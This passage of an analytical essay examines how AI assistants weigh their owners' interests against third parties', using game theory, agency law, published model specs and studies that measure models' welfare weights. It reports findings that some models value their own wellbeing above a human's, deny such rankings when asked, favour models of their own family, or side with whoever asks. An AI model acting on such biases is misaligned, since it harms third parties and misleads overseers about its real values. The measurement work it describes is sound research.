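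One of Hanson's two replies is that any extra weight on Harriet, however small, could lead Robbie to steal or cut in line for her. The queue example supports this, but the size of the weight still matters. A theft victim usually loses more than the thief gains, since Bob also has to replace his cards and worry about the next time. If his loss is 1.5 times Ann's gain, an assistant with a ratio of 1.4 leaves his money alone, while Robbie would take it whatever the loss. Hanson's reply shows that a modest ratio can't replace a rule against cheating, but it still does much less damage than total loyalty.

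Hanson also replies that Russell seems to imagine a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If most people have one, the other robots will watch for violations and work together to discourage them, and cheating will be no worse than with clever human servants. Shah similarly points to the social penalties people already impose on each other, and says the outcome depends on whether AI makes it easier to break norms or to catch and punish those who do. Neither offers evidence about which effect is larger. The reply is also weakest for the people who most need protection, such as Bob, who has no assistant to spot what Ann's assistant has done.

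### One number for two jobs

Russell worries that the loyal robot will harm people and that the impartial one will spend its time on people other than its owner. Sometimes no single owner ratio can prevent both. Suppose an hour of the assistant's time is worth 1 to Ann and 50 to a stranger in desperate need. The ratio must be above 50 to keep the assistant working for Ann, but at that ratio it would also impose a loss of 50 on Bob to gain 1 for Ann.

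The simplest solution is to restrict the assistant's options. If its job covers only Ann's bookings, messages and purchases, it can't choose to spend the hour on a stranger, and the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's can be much lower in the conflicts that remain. The theorem allows this because its weighted sum can rank any set of options. Buyers would probably accept it too, since they fear an assistant that leaves their tasks to do something else. The assistant would help the stranger only if Ann asked, which is also true of almost everything else she owns.

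A commenter on Hanson's review suggests that a utility function can weigh gains and losses from the status quo differently. The assistant could count other people's losses in full and their gains at, say, a hundredth. The stranger's gain of 50 would then count as 0.5, so the assistant would stay with Ann, but a loss of 50 to Bob would still count as 50. This fits the common view that harming people is worse than failing to help them.

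But it can violate the Pareto principle. Suppose a plan gives Ann a sure gain of 0.2 and gives Bob an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1. Bob expects to gain 1, so both want the plan. The assistant scores it at 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.03 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.285 and refuses. The designer could avoid this by applying the discount to Bob's expected gain of 1 instead of to each outcome, which gives 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21. But then the assistant no longer ranks lotteries by expected utility, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to it. For an assistant that mostly handles small, predictable matters, that may be a reasonable trade-off.

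### Loyalty in law

In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal and owes the principal a duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, illustrate the duty with an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill the principal $10,000 and keep the difference, because everything the agent does in that role must benefit the principal.

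Riedl and Desai apply this to software that shops for people. A user wants an item for less than $500, and the assistant finds it at $425 and $450. It buys at $450 because the company that runs the assistant has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer, but a human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty. In another version, the assistant picks the more expensive seller because that seller opposes animal cruelty, which fits the values the assistant was trained on. Riedl and Desai count this as disloyal too.

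An assistant with equal weights handles both cases badly. Paying $450 moves $25 from Ann to the seller, and if a dollar matters equally to both, the assistant is indifferent. If a dollar matters three times as much to a struggling seller, the assistant deliberately pays the higher price, and only an owner ratio above 3 would make it prefer the lower one. Few people would keep a shopping assistant that did this, and the law of agency requires agents to act loyally for their principal's benefit.

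The same law has much less bearing on Bob. The duty of loyalty mainly protects the principal from the agent's own interests and, in Riedl and Desai's extension, from those of the company behind the assistant. Other rules protect third parties. They can treat an agent who doesn't disclose a principal as the buyer, and they can sue an agent who exceeds the authority the principal gave. These rules help a seller who makes a contract through Ann's assistant, but Bob has made no such contract. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to be loyal except where loyalty would break the law, and cutting in line, as in Russell's example, is legal. They also warn against treating software as a human agent, since fines and prison don't deter it.

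Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the fiduciary duty on the developer. A fiduciary has undertaken to act in another person's interest, and that person reasonably relies on them. Developers control how an assistant behaves, while users can't check that it serves them and come to depend on it over months of use. Lange argues that developers therefore owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and can breach these duties even when no user suffers harm. A developer who tunes an assistant to keep people using it may have a conflict of loyalty.

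Lange leaves open what should happen when two users' interests conflict, which is the question here. If Ann and Bob both use the same company's assistant, the company owes loyalty to both, and loyalty alone doesn't determine how it should divide Saturday between them.

### The moral permission to favour someone

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that people aren't always obliged to do what is best overall. Each person may give their own interests and commitments more weight than other people's, up to some multiple. Scheffler called this an agent-centred prerogative, and the multiple works much like an owner ratio. His reason was that people naturally care about their own lives and projects in a way that doesn't depend on how much these matter impartially.

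An assistant has no life of its own to protect in this sense, so the permission has to come from Ann. She may favour herself to some extent, and she may ask someone else to do it for her, as people do when they hire a lawyer. This suggests an upper limit on the extra weight, since Ann can't give her assistant more permission than she has. If it would be wrong for her to make Bob worse off by 10 to gain 1, it is wrong for her assistant too. She can also waive the permission, so the ratio it justifies is a maximum, and an owner who wants a fairer assistant should be able to have one.

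The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that Scheffler's multiple permits too much. If it is large enough to let Ann keep $10,000 that could have saved a stranger's life, it also lets her kill a stranger to gain $10,000. This is the problem of using one number both for declining to help and for doing harm, and defenders of the permission can respond in the same ways. They can limit the permission to cases where Ann declines to help, or add a separate rule against harming people.

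Another reason to set an assistant's ratio below what ordinary morality allows its owner is that the assistant can look for an advantage in every transaction. People favour themselves only now and then, with limited time and cunning, and most customs about how much selfishness to tolerate developed under those limits. Bob would forgive Ann for imposing on him once a month, but a hundred small impositions a week would be harder to accept, even if she were entitled to each one taken alone.

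### What the companies publish

The published rules for the leading assistants set duties and limits but contain no numbers. OpenAI revised its rules on 29 October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which organises them around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms. Harm minimisation and care both apply to Bob.

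The earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command, in descending order of authority: fixed root rules, OpenAI's system messages, instructions from the application's developer, the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. The model should honour a user's request unless something higher in the chain forbids it. Text from anyone else has no authority of its own, so Ann's assistant would treat an email from Bob as information, not as orders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old text with the new and found the chain of command and the absolute prohibitions essentially unchanged.

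The revision did change one rule that matters to third parties, the requirement to control and communicate side effects. Users could not override it before, but it is now a user-level principle, which they can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports the AI model Opus's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. If Bob's lost afternoon counts as a side effect, Ann can tell the assistant to disregard it, as long as she asks for nothing that a higher rule forbids.

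OpenAI has also ruled out the impartial robot. It explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. Riedl and Desai object that the chain of command puts the platform and the developer above the user. An assistant that a car-rental firm offers to the public could favour the firm without the user knowing.

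Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes principals, on whose behalf its model Claude acts, from people whose interests Claude should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. Helpfulness usually means helpfulness to principals. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side but not represent their interests. The document doesn't specify how much weight the interests of non-principals should get. On its website, Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, though some specialised models don't fully fit it.

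Neither set of rules is equivalent to an owner ratio, because the rules cover the means as well as the result, and a welfare weight applies only to the result. If Ann asks for the car all day, either company's assistant will probably book it, which suggests a ratio above 1.75. If she asks it to forge a message from Bob giving up his afternoon, it should refuse, even though Bob would lose the same afternoon in both cases.

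Anthropic's guidance on negotiation can leave both parties worse off, as the earlier examples of shifting weights would suggest. Suppose Claude is buying a table for Ann. While it negotiates, it ignores the seller's interests and insists on next-day delivery, which benefits Ann by 10 and harms the seller by 15. Once the sale is agreed, it counts both people equally and does the seller a favour that harms Ann by 12 and benefits the seller by 13. Ann and the seller each end up 2 worse off than if Claude had done neither. This is a harsh reading of "considerate", and a sensible assistant would notice that nobody gains. But to notice this, it would have to compare gains and losses across the whole sale, and the rules don't describe how to do that.

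### Two owners with an assistant each

Now suppose Bob buys an assistant too. Each assistant can make a last-minute change to the neighbours' shared bookings that gives its owner a gain of 2 and the other neighbour a loss of 3.

| | Bob's assistant holds back | Bob's assistant acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's assistant holds back** | Ann 0, Bob 0 | Ann −3, Bob 2 |
| **Ann's assistant acts** | Ann 2, Bob −3 | Ann −1, Bob −1 |

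If both assistants have an owner ratio of r, acting changes an assistant's score by 2r − 3, whatever the other assistant does. Both therefore act if r is above 1.5, which leaves each owner at −1, and hold back if r is below 1.5, which leaves each owner at 0. Raising r from below 1.5 to above it makes both owners worse off, a pattern economists call the prisoner's dilemma.

Each assistant still satisfies the theorem. With a ratio of 2, Ann's assistant scores the four results as 0 if both hold back, 1 if only it acts, −4 if only Bob's acts and −3 if both act. Like both neighbours, it ranks everyone holding back above everyone acting. But it controls only its own action, and acting adds 1 to its score whatever Bob's assistant does. The Pareto conditions apply to one ranking at a time, and the theorem doesn't cover what two rankings produce together, which here is a worse result for everybody.

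Efficiency requires the assistants to share one set of weights. If both maximise the same weighted sum with positive weights and coordinate their actions, no alternative can be better for one neighbour without being worse for the other, because such an alternative would have a higher weighted sum. The shared weights needn't be equal. If both assistants count Ann twice as heavily as Bob, Ann's assistant acts, since 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, and Bob's assistant doesn't, since 2 − 2 × 3 = −4. Ann gets 2 and Bob gets −3. This outcome is Pareto efficient because every other cell of the table is worse for Ann, but Bob would have little reason to agree to it.

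It follows that two assistants can both favour their owners only by weighing the neighbours differently. Let Ann's assistant have an owner ratio of $r_A$ and Bob's an owner ratio of $r_B$. Ann's assistant values a unit for Ann at $r_A$ units for Bob, and Bob's assistant values it at $1/r_B$. These are equal only if

$$r_A \times r_B = 1.$$

Whenever the product of the two ratios is above 1, there is some pair of actions that the assistants will take and that together leave both owners worse off. This can happen even if one assistant gives the other neighbour more weight than its owner. Suppose Ann's assistant has a ratio of 3, while Bob's counts Bob at half of Ann, a ratio of 0.5, so the product is 1.5. Ann's assistant will take an action that raises Ann's welfare by 1 and lowers Bob's by 2.8, because 3 × 1 exceeds 2.8. Bob's assistant will take one that raises Bob's welfare by 2.5 and lowers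 Ann's by 1.2, because 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 exceeds 1.2. Together, the two actions change Ann's welfare by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and Bob's by 2.5 − 2.8 = −0.3.

Too much generosity does the same damage. If each assistant gives its owner half the weight it gives the other neighbour, it will give up 3 of its owner's utility to provide 2 to the other, because it counts the owner's loss as only 1.5. Each owner then loses 3 and gains 2, so both end at −1 again.

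The same arithmetic holds for larger groups. Suppose 1,001 people have such assistants, and each action costs the others 3 in total, or 0.003 each. Everyone gains 2 from their own assistant and loses 3 to the other thousand, ending at −1. This is Russell's worry about legal tricks on a large scale, except that the owners of the loyal robots are also among the victims. It also changes what Lange's duty of loyalty implies for a company that supplies both neighbours. If Ann's and Bob's assistants each pushed hard for their owner, both would look loyal in every conversation, but a company that cared about both customers would set the ratio below 1.5.

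### Agreements, liability and caps

The assistants could agree to hold back. With ratios of 2, each scores the agreement at 0 and the fight at −3, so both would accept it. But each could still raise its score by 1 by breaking the agreement. If the same choice comes up every week, and one breach ends the agreement for good, the cheat gains 1 once and then loses 3 in every later week. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile as long as each week there is at least a 25 percent chance of another. For purely loyal assistants the figure is about 67 percent, because they count only the owner's gain of 2 now against a loss of 1 in every later week. Neighbours who share a car easily meet either condition, but people who meet once in a queue don't.

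An agreement also depends on what each side can do without one. Suppose Ann's assistant can still gain her 2 by making Bob lose 3, but Bob's can gain him only 1 by making Ann lose 1.5. If both act, Ann ends at 0.5 and Bob at −2. A purely loyal assistant would refuse to stop unless Bob paid Ann at least 0.5. An assistant that gives Ann twice Bob's weight would agree that both should stop without any payment, since its score would rise from −1 to 0. Ann would then be at least 0.5 worse off than with a purely loyal assistant. People without an assistant may be left out of the agreement. If Carol has none, Ann's and Bob's assistants can reach one at her expense.

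Liability changes the incentive directly. If Ann has to compensate Bob in full whenever her assistant costs him 3, she nets 2 − 3 = −1 from the action, and even a purely loyal assistant holds back. If Bob discovers only some of these actions, a purely loyal assistant holds back when the chance of discovery is above two thirds, and an assistant with a ratio of 2 holds back when it is above one third. A lower ratio therefore makes Hanson's mutual policing easier, because a smaller chance of discovery is enough. Policing won't work for losses of 0.003, which nobody will notice or take to court. Laws also have a deeper problem, according to Shah's report of Russell's view: a capable system can find ways around them, just as it can around a badly written objective.

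The remaining option is to cap the ratio itself. A cap just below 1.5 would solve the example in the table, but the assistant would still take actions that make others lose 1.2 times what the owner gains. Only a cap of 1 removes every wasteful action, and it also removes the owner's extra weight. A cap between these values limits the waste. With a cap of 1.2, an action that gains 1 for the owner can make other people lose at most 1.2, so the net loss is at most 0.2. If the assistant's job covers only the owner's affairs, buyers lose little that they want with a ratio this close to 1, because the assistant still works for them all day and breaks ties in their favour.

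Buyers still have a reason to prefer an assistant without a cap. If Bob's assistant has a cap, Ann gets 2 without one and 0 with one. If Bob's has no cap, she gets −1 without one and −3 with one. A company that adopted a cap on its own would therefore lose customers to one that didn't, so the cap would need to be an industry standard or a law.

Russell argues in *If We Succeed* that economic incentives would favour strict standards early on, because failures damage whole industries, and notes that phone apps already have to meet such standards. Russell is less hopeful about enforcement and compares it to the world's poor record against malicious software. The incentive is also weaker for this kind of failure, because many people each losing 1 without knowing why are unlikely to cause a scandal that damages the industry.

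A cap must also cover the assistant's helpers, or a capped assistant could hand the job to an uncapped one. Mowshowitz points to a suitable rule in the 2026 Model Spec, which forbids the model to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. The cap also does little to protect Bob if the assistant underestimates what is at stake for him because it knows Ann far better.

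## Measuring the weights an assistant applies

A cap on the owner ratio is useful only if someone can measure the ratio in a finished assistant. Training may leave a model favouring its user to a degree that nobody chose or wrote down. A tester has to infer the weights from the assistant's choices, much as Ann's bets revealed her 0.6 for the morning.

### Finding the switching point

The tester first needs a common unit, such as counting a full day's driving as 1 for each neighbour and a day without the car as 0. The tester then lets the assistant choose between booking the day for Bob for certain and entering a lottery that gives Ann the day with probability p and otherwise gives it to no one. An assistant with an owner ratio of r values these options at 1 and r × p, so it switches at p = 1/r. If it books for Bob when p is 40 percent, enters the lottery at 60 percent and wavers at 50 percent,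 the ratio is 2.

Language models often answer the same question differently on different tries, so the tester repeats each question and looks for the point where the assistant picks each option half the time. The tester should also swap the order of the options. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labeled A, so a tester who used only one order would have recorded a firm preference that did not exist.

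Trades should also run in both directions, because an assistant may be reluctant to change anything. Suppose the assistant saves Ann ten minutes only if Bob loses less than ten, and gives up ten of Ann's minutes only if Bob gains more than forty. The first answer suggests that it gives Ann's minutes the same weight as Bob's, and the second suggests four times the weight. Both answers fit an assistant that gives Ann's minutes twice the weight and makes a change only if the weighted benefits are more than twice the weighted costs. If its reluctance is the same in both directions, the geometric mean of the two ratios, √(1 × 4) = 2, recovers the ratio of the weights.

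To vary the stakes, a tester can adapt the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a $100 version in which the recipient gets four dollars for every dollar given. If the assistant divides Ann's money and each dollar given to Bob is multiplied by m, an assistant that values a dollar equally for both neighbours should give Bob nothing when m is below r and everything when m is above it. Splitting the money suggests that the assistant values each extra dollar less as a neighbour receives more, or that it is following a custom such as fifty-fifty. The tester needs more than one wording, because *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that slight changes to the prompt significantly affect how models play.

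Everyday errands are poor tests of welfare weights because customs affect how people do them. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave 30 errands to six models from 2023 and 2024 and to 100 American crowdworkers. Three quarters of the people paid 11 percent more to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market instead of a chain store, but most of the models rarely did. GPT-3.5 regularly tipped less than 10 percent in a restaurant, while Gemini and the crowdworkers averaged nearly 20 percent. A tip moves money from the owner to a waiter dollar for dollar, so a tester who read it as a welfare weight would conclude that Gemini doesn't favour its owner at all, when it has more likely learned how much Americans tip.

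### What the theorem lets a tester check

The switching point gives a welfare weight only if the assistant behaves like a weighted sum elsewhere.

| Check | A test with Ann and Bob | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Does it follow shared preferences? | Offer the split day (Y) against a coin toss between X and Z, which both neighbours like less | Its objective contains something besides their utilities, such as a taste for equal chances, or the tester has their utilities wrong |
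| Is the ratio constant? | Repeat the trade with larger stakes, with money instead of time, and in other words | If stakes matter, the tester's unit doesn't match the assistant's. If the subject matters, it has a separate rate for each, which can cost both neighbours. If wording matters, there is no stable weight to report |
| Does it value a lottery at its expected value? | Halve both chances at the switching point, so that Ann's 50 percent against Bob's certainty becomes 25 against 50 | It misjudges probabilities, or certainty and fair chances matter to it for their own sake |

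An assistant that fails the last check may still have a usable exchange rate for sure outcomes, but the tester can't apply that rate to risky ones. An assistant with a ratio of 1,000 can pass all three checks, so passing them doesn't show that its weights are fair.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran tests of this kind on 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and had each model pick the better of two, showing each pair in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats an outcome's utility as varying randomly around an average. The chance that a language model picks one outcome over another depends on the gap between their average utilities, divided by their combined spread. When the gap equals the combined spread, the language model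 has an 84 percent chance of picking the outcome with the higher average.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In these models, the utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was also closer to the expected utility of its prizes.

For the exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied quantities, such as the number of people saved in a given country, and fitted the curve

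$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

for N units of each good X. Setting two curves equal gives the number of one good that matches a number of the other. By this measure GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. It also placed Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese above American, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked outright, the same model may deny any such ranking.

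The curve's logarithmic shape is a problem for reading these rates as welfare weights. Going from 1 life to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 100, so a coin toss between saving 1 person and saving 100 is worth the same as saving 10 for certain. Suppose there are 100 patients, each equally likely to be among the people saved. The toss gives each a 50.5 percent chance of surviving, and saving 11 for certain gives each an 11 percent chance. All of them would prefer the toss, but a model that applied the curve to lotteries would save the 11. It would therefore fail the check on shared preferences even if it weighted all nationalities equally.

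The size of the gap between countries also depends heavily on how the question is asked. The prompt described two states of the world without saying that the people in the option not chosen would die. When one reader reran the released code with the deaths spelled out, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and its rate of Christian to atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The study's lead author replied that the prompts were meant to ask about news against an assumed background, and that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1. When another experiment let GPT-4o call two options equal, it consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality.

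So GPT-4o fails the check on wording, and the 10 to 1 ratio comes from one prompt. The order of Nigeria, Japan and the United States stayed the same after the rewording, which is some evidence of a real but much smaller bias. The reworded question is also closer to what an assistant does, because booking the car for Ann takes it away from Bob.

### Newer models, and whether the answers predict conduct

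Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the elicitation on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Blind judges preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8 percent, so they were able to write better.

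This is a reason not to infer an assistant's weights from a questionnaire. It is weaker evidence about bookings, because an assistant booking a car is choosing between outcomes, as it does in the questionnaire, rather than deciding how hard to work. A tester can avoid relying on the questionnaire by giving the assistant a realistic calendar in a sandbox and counting what it books.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, asking for instance which of two people the model cares about more. It turns the answers into Elo scores. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the model picks the higher-ranked person, not that it gives that person 10 times the weight. If an assistant gave Ann 1.01 times Bob's weight and always chose accordingly, it would pick her every time, and the gap between their scores would have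 no limit. Only trades with varying amounts can show how much Bob would have to lose before the assistant's answer changed.

### Dividing work among many recipients

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models each hand out tasks to 12 smaller language models, and they counted more tasks as more welfare. Each of the 63 runs had 50 tasks. The score is efficiency multiplied by fairness. Efficiency is successes divided by cost. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, so it is 1 when every recipient gets the same number of tasks. Some recipients were reliably better than others, so favouring them raised efficiency but lowered fairness.

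| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest score) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Simple rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Simple rule: recipients with the highest return so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| Random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |

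Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly utilitarian, putting output ahead of equality. The table only partly supports this. No model reached 70 on efficiency, while a simple rule reached 122. GPT-5-High did worse than DeepSeek on both efficiency and equality, which no pair of weights on the two can explain. Shi and colleagues also found that models at the top of general chat rankings relied more on the recipients' initial ratings than on their results, so part of what looks like a value is a mistaken belief about who does good work.

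Shi and colleagues added a persuasive line to the instructions of ten models. Promising rewards for equal distribution and threatening penalties for inequality each raised fairness by 0.08 on average, and lowered efficiency by 7.28 and 6.26 respectively. Appeals to social norms or to fairness as a value raised fairness by only 0.03 and 0.02. Threats affected Claude Sonnet 4 most, raising its fairness by 0.23 and lowering its efficiency by 17.92. Limiting reasoning to one sentence had the opposite effect, cutting DeepSeek-V3's fairness from 0.59 to 0.45. A tester should therefore measure Ann's assistant under the pressure it will face in use, including a threatening email from Bob, and allow it the same amount of reasoning it will have then.

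### Training a chosen objective into a model

A developer who dislikes the measured weights can try to train the assistant to apply different ones. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of solved economic games. They trained one version to maximise its own payoff and the other to follow the preferences of *homo moralis*, an economic model of an agent that combines its own payoff with the payoff it would get if everybody acted the same way.

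The training carried over to decisions outside the games. Both versions endorsed self-driving cars that save the greater number of people. The self-interested version became less willing to buy one when family members would be at risk, while the moral version's answer did not depend on who was in the car. The models also set prices as one of two competing sellers. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the standard competitive price and the moral version charged well below it. When the prompt hinted at collusion, both versions and the original GPT-4o charged more, and the original came close to a monopoly price.

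An assistant with *Homo moralis* preferences can mislead a tester. Suppose a last-minute booking change gains its owner 2 and costs the other neighbour 3, but leaves both at −1 if both assistants make it. An assistant that puts a share k of its weight on "what if everybody did this", and the rest on its owner's payoff, scores the change at 2(1 − k) − k = 2 − 3k, so it holds back whenever k is above two thirds. It makes the same choice as an assistant with an owner ratio below 1.5, but gives Bob's welfare no weight. A change that only Ann's assistant could ever make would reveal the difference, since there is no "everybody" to imagine.

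### Changing who the user is

The lives and task-sharing experiments didn't involve an owner. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) comes closer to measuring the extra weight an assistant gives its owner. In its experiments, Qwen3-32B chose between two tasks and then did the one it picked. Tasks were framed to benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. The model's fitted preference for helping the user over a third party was 1.57, and it fell to 0.15 after training on synthetic documents in which people mostly use AI to exploit others. The pattern was less clear in a second model. These figures are gaps between fitted utilities, so they don't show how large a loss to the third party the model would accept. But they do show that training on documents about users in general can nearly erase a model's preference for its own user.

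Some models side with whoever is asking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this moral sycophancy and points out that it requires inconsistent judgements, since the same model clears both parties to one quarrel. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests for it by presenting 1,591 conflicts from each side. It also measures a related habit, affirming the writers of posts who were in the wrong, at different stages of training a small model, SmolLM3 3B. The model affirmed the writer in 4.7 percent of replies before it was trained on example answers, 62.0 percent afterwards and 52.7 percent in its final form. Preference training, which is usually blamed, came after the increase. These results don't measure an owner ratio, because an assistant can book the car for Ann without telling her she deserves it. For the same reason, a tester shouldn't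 take the assistant's opinion of who deserves the car as evidence of its weights.

Changing who Bob is can matter as well. According to *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude and Gemini show more regard for models of their own family than for other models. If Bob's assistant runs on the same model as Ann's, he may get a better deal than a neighbour whose assistant doesn't.

### Favouritism or a belief about stakes

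Suppose every test returns a ratio of 2. Only the product of weight and unit can be inferred from choices, so the assistant may be counting Ann's welfare double, or it may be counting the neighbours equally and believing that a day's driving does Ann twice as much good as it does Bob. The remedy for favouritism is to lower Ann's weight, while the remedy for a false belief is better information about Bob.

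Swapping which party to a dispute is the user helps to measure separately how much a model agrees with a position, whoever holds it, and how much it agrees with the user, whatever the position. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for 60 disputes. It makes each party the user in turn and presents the two accounts in both orders, which gives 240 prompts with otherwise identical text.

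The same swap works on trades. Let f be the factor by which the assistant multiplies its owner's weight, and let s be its estimate of Ann's stake divided by Bob's. The measured ratio of Ann to Bob is f × s when Ann is the owner and s/f when Bob is. If the two measurements are 3 and 0.75, then f = √(3/0.75) = 2 and s = √(3 × 0.75) = 1.5, so the assistant doubles its owner's weight and estimates Ann's stake in the car at 1.5 times Bob's.

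The swap works only if the assistant knows the same things in both runs. If it knows its owner better in each run, that will look like favouritism, so the tester should give it the same information each time. The assistant may also infer that whoever asks for the car wants it more. To test for that, the tester can tell it that both neighbours asked and that a coin toss decided which of them would own the assistant.

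The tester can also ask the assistant directly how far Bob and Ann would each walk to get the car for the afternoon. The tester can do this in a separate session where no booking depends on the answer, since a model may adjust its estimates to justify a choice it has just made. If the estimates are accurate and the ratio is still 2, favouritism is the likelier explanation. If the assistant underestimates how far Bob would walk, correcting the estimate should lower the ratio.

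However careful the tester is, the measured weights depend on the chosen unit. If the unit treats a day's driving as worth the same to both neighbours and ignores Bob's broken leg, an impartial assistant that knows about the leg will appear to give its owner a weight of one third, and the tester will report that it is biased against its owner.
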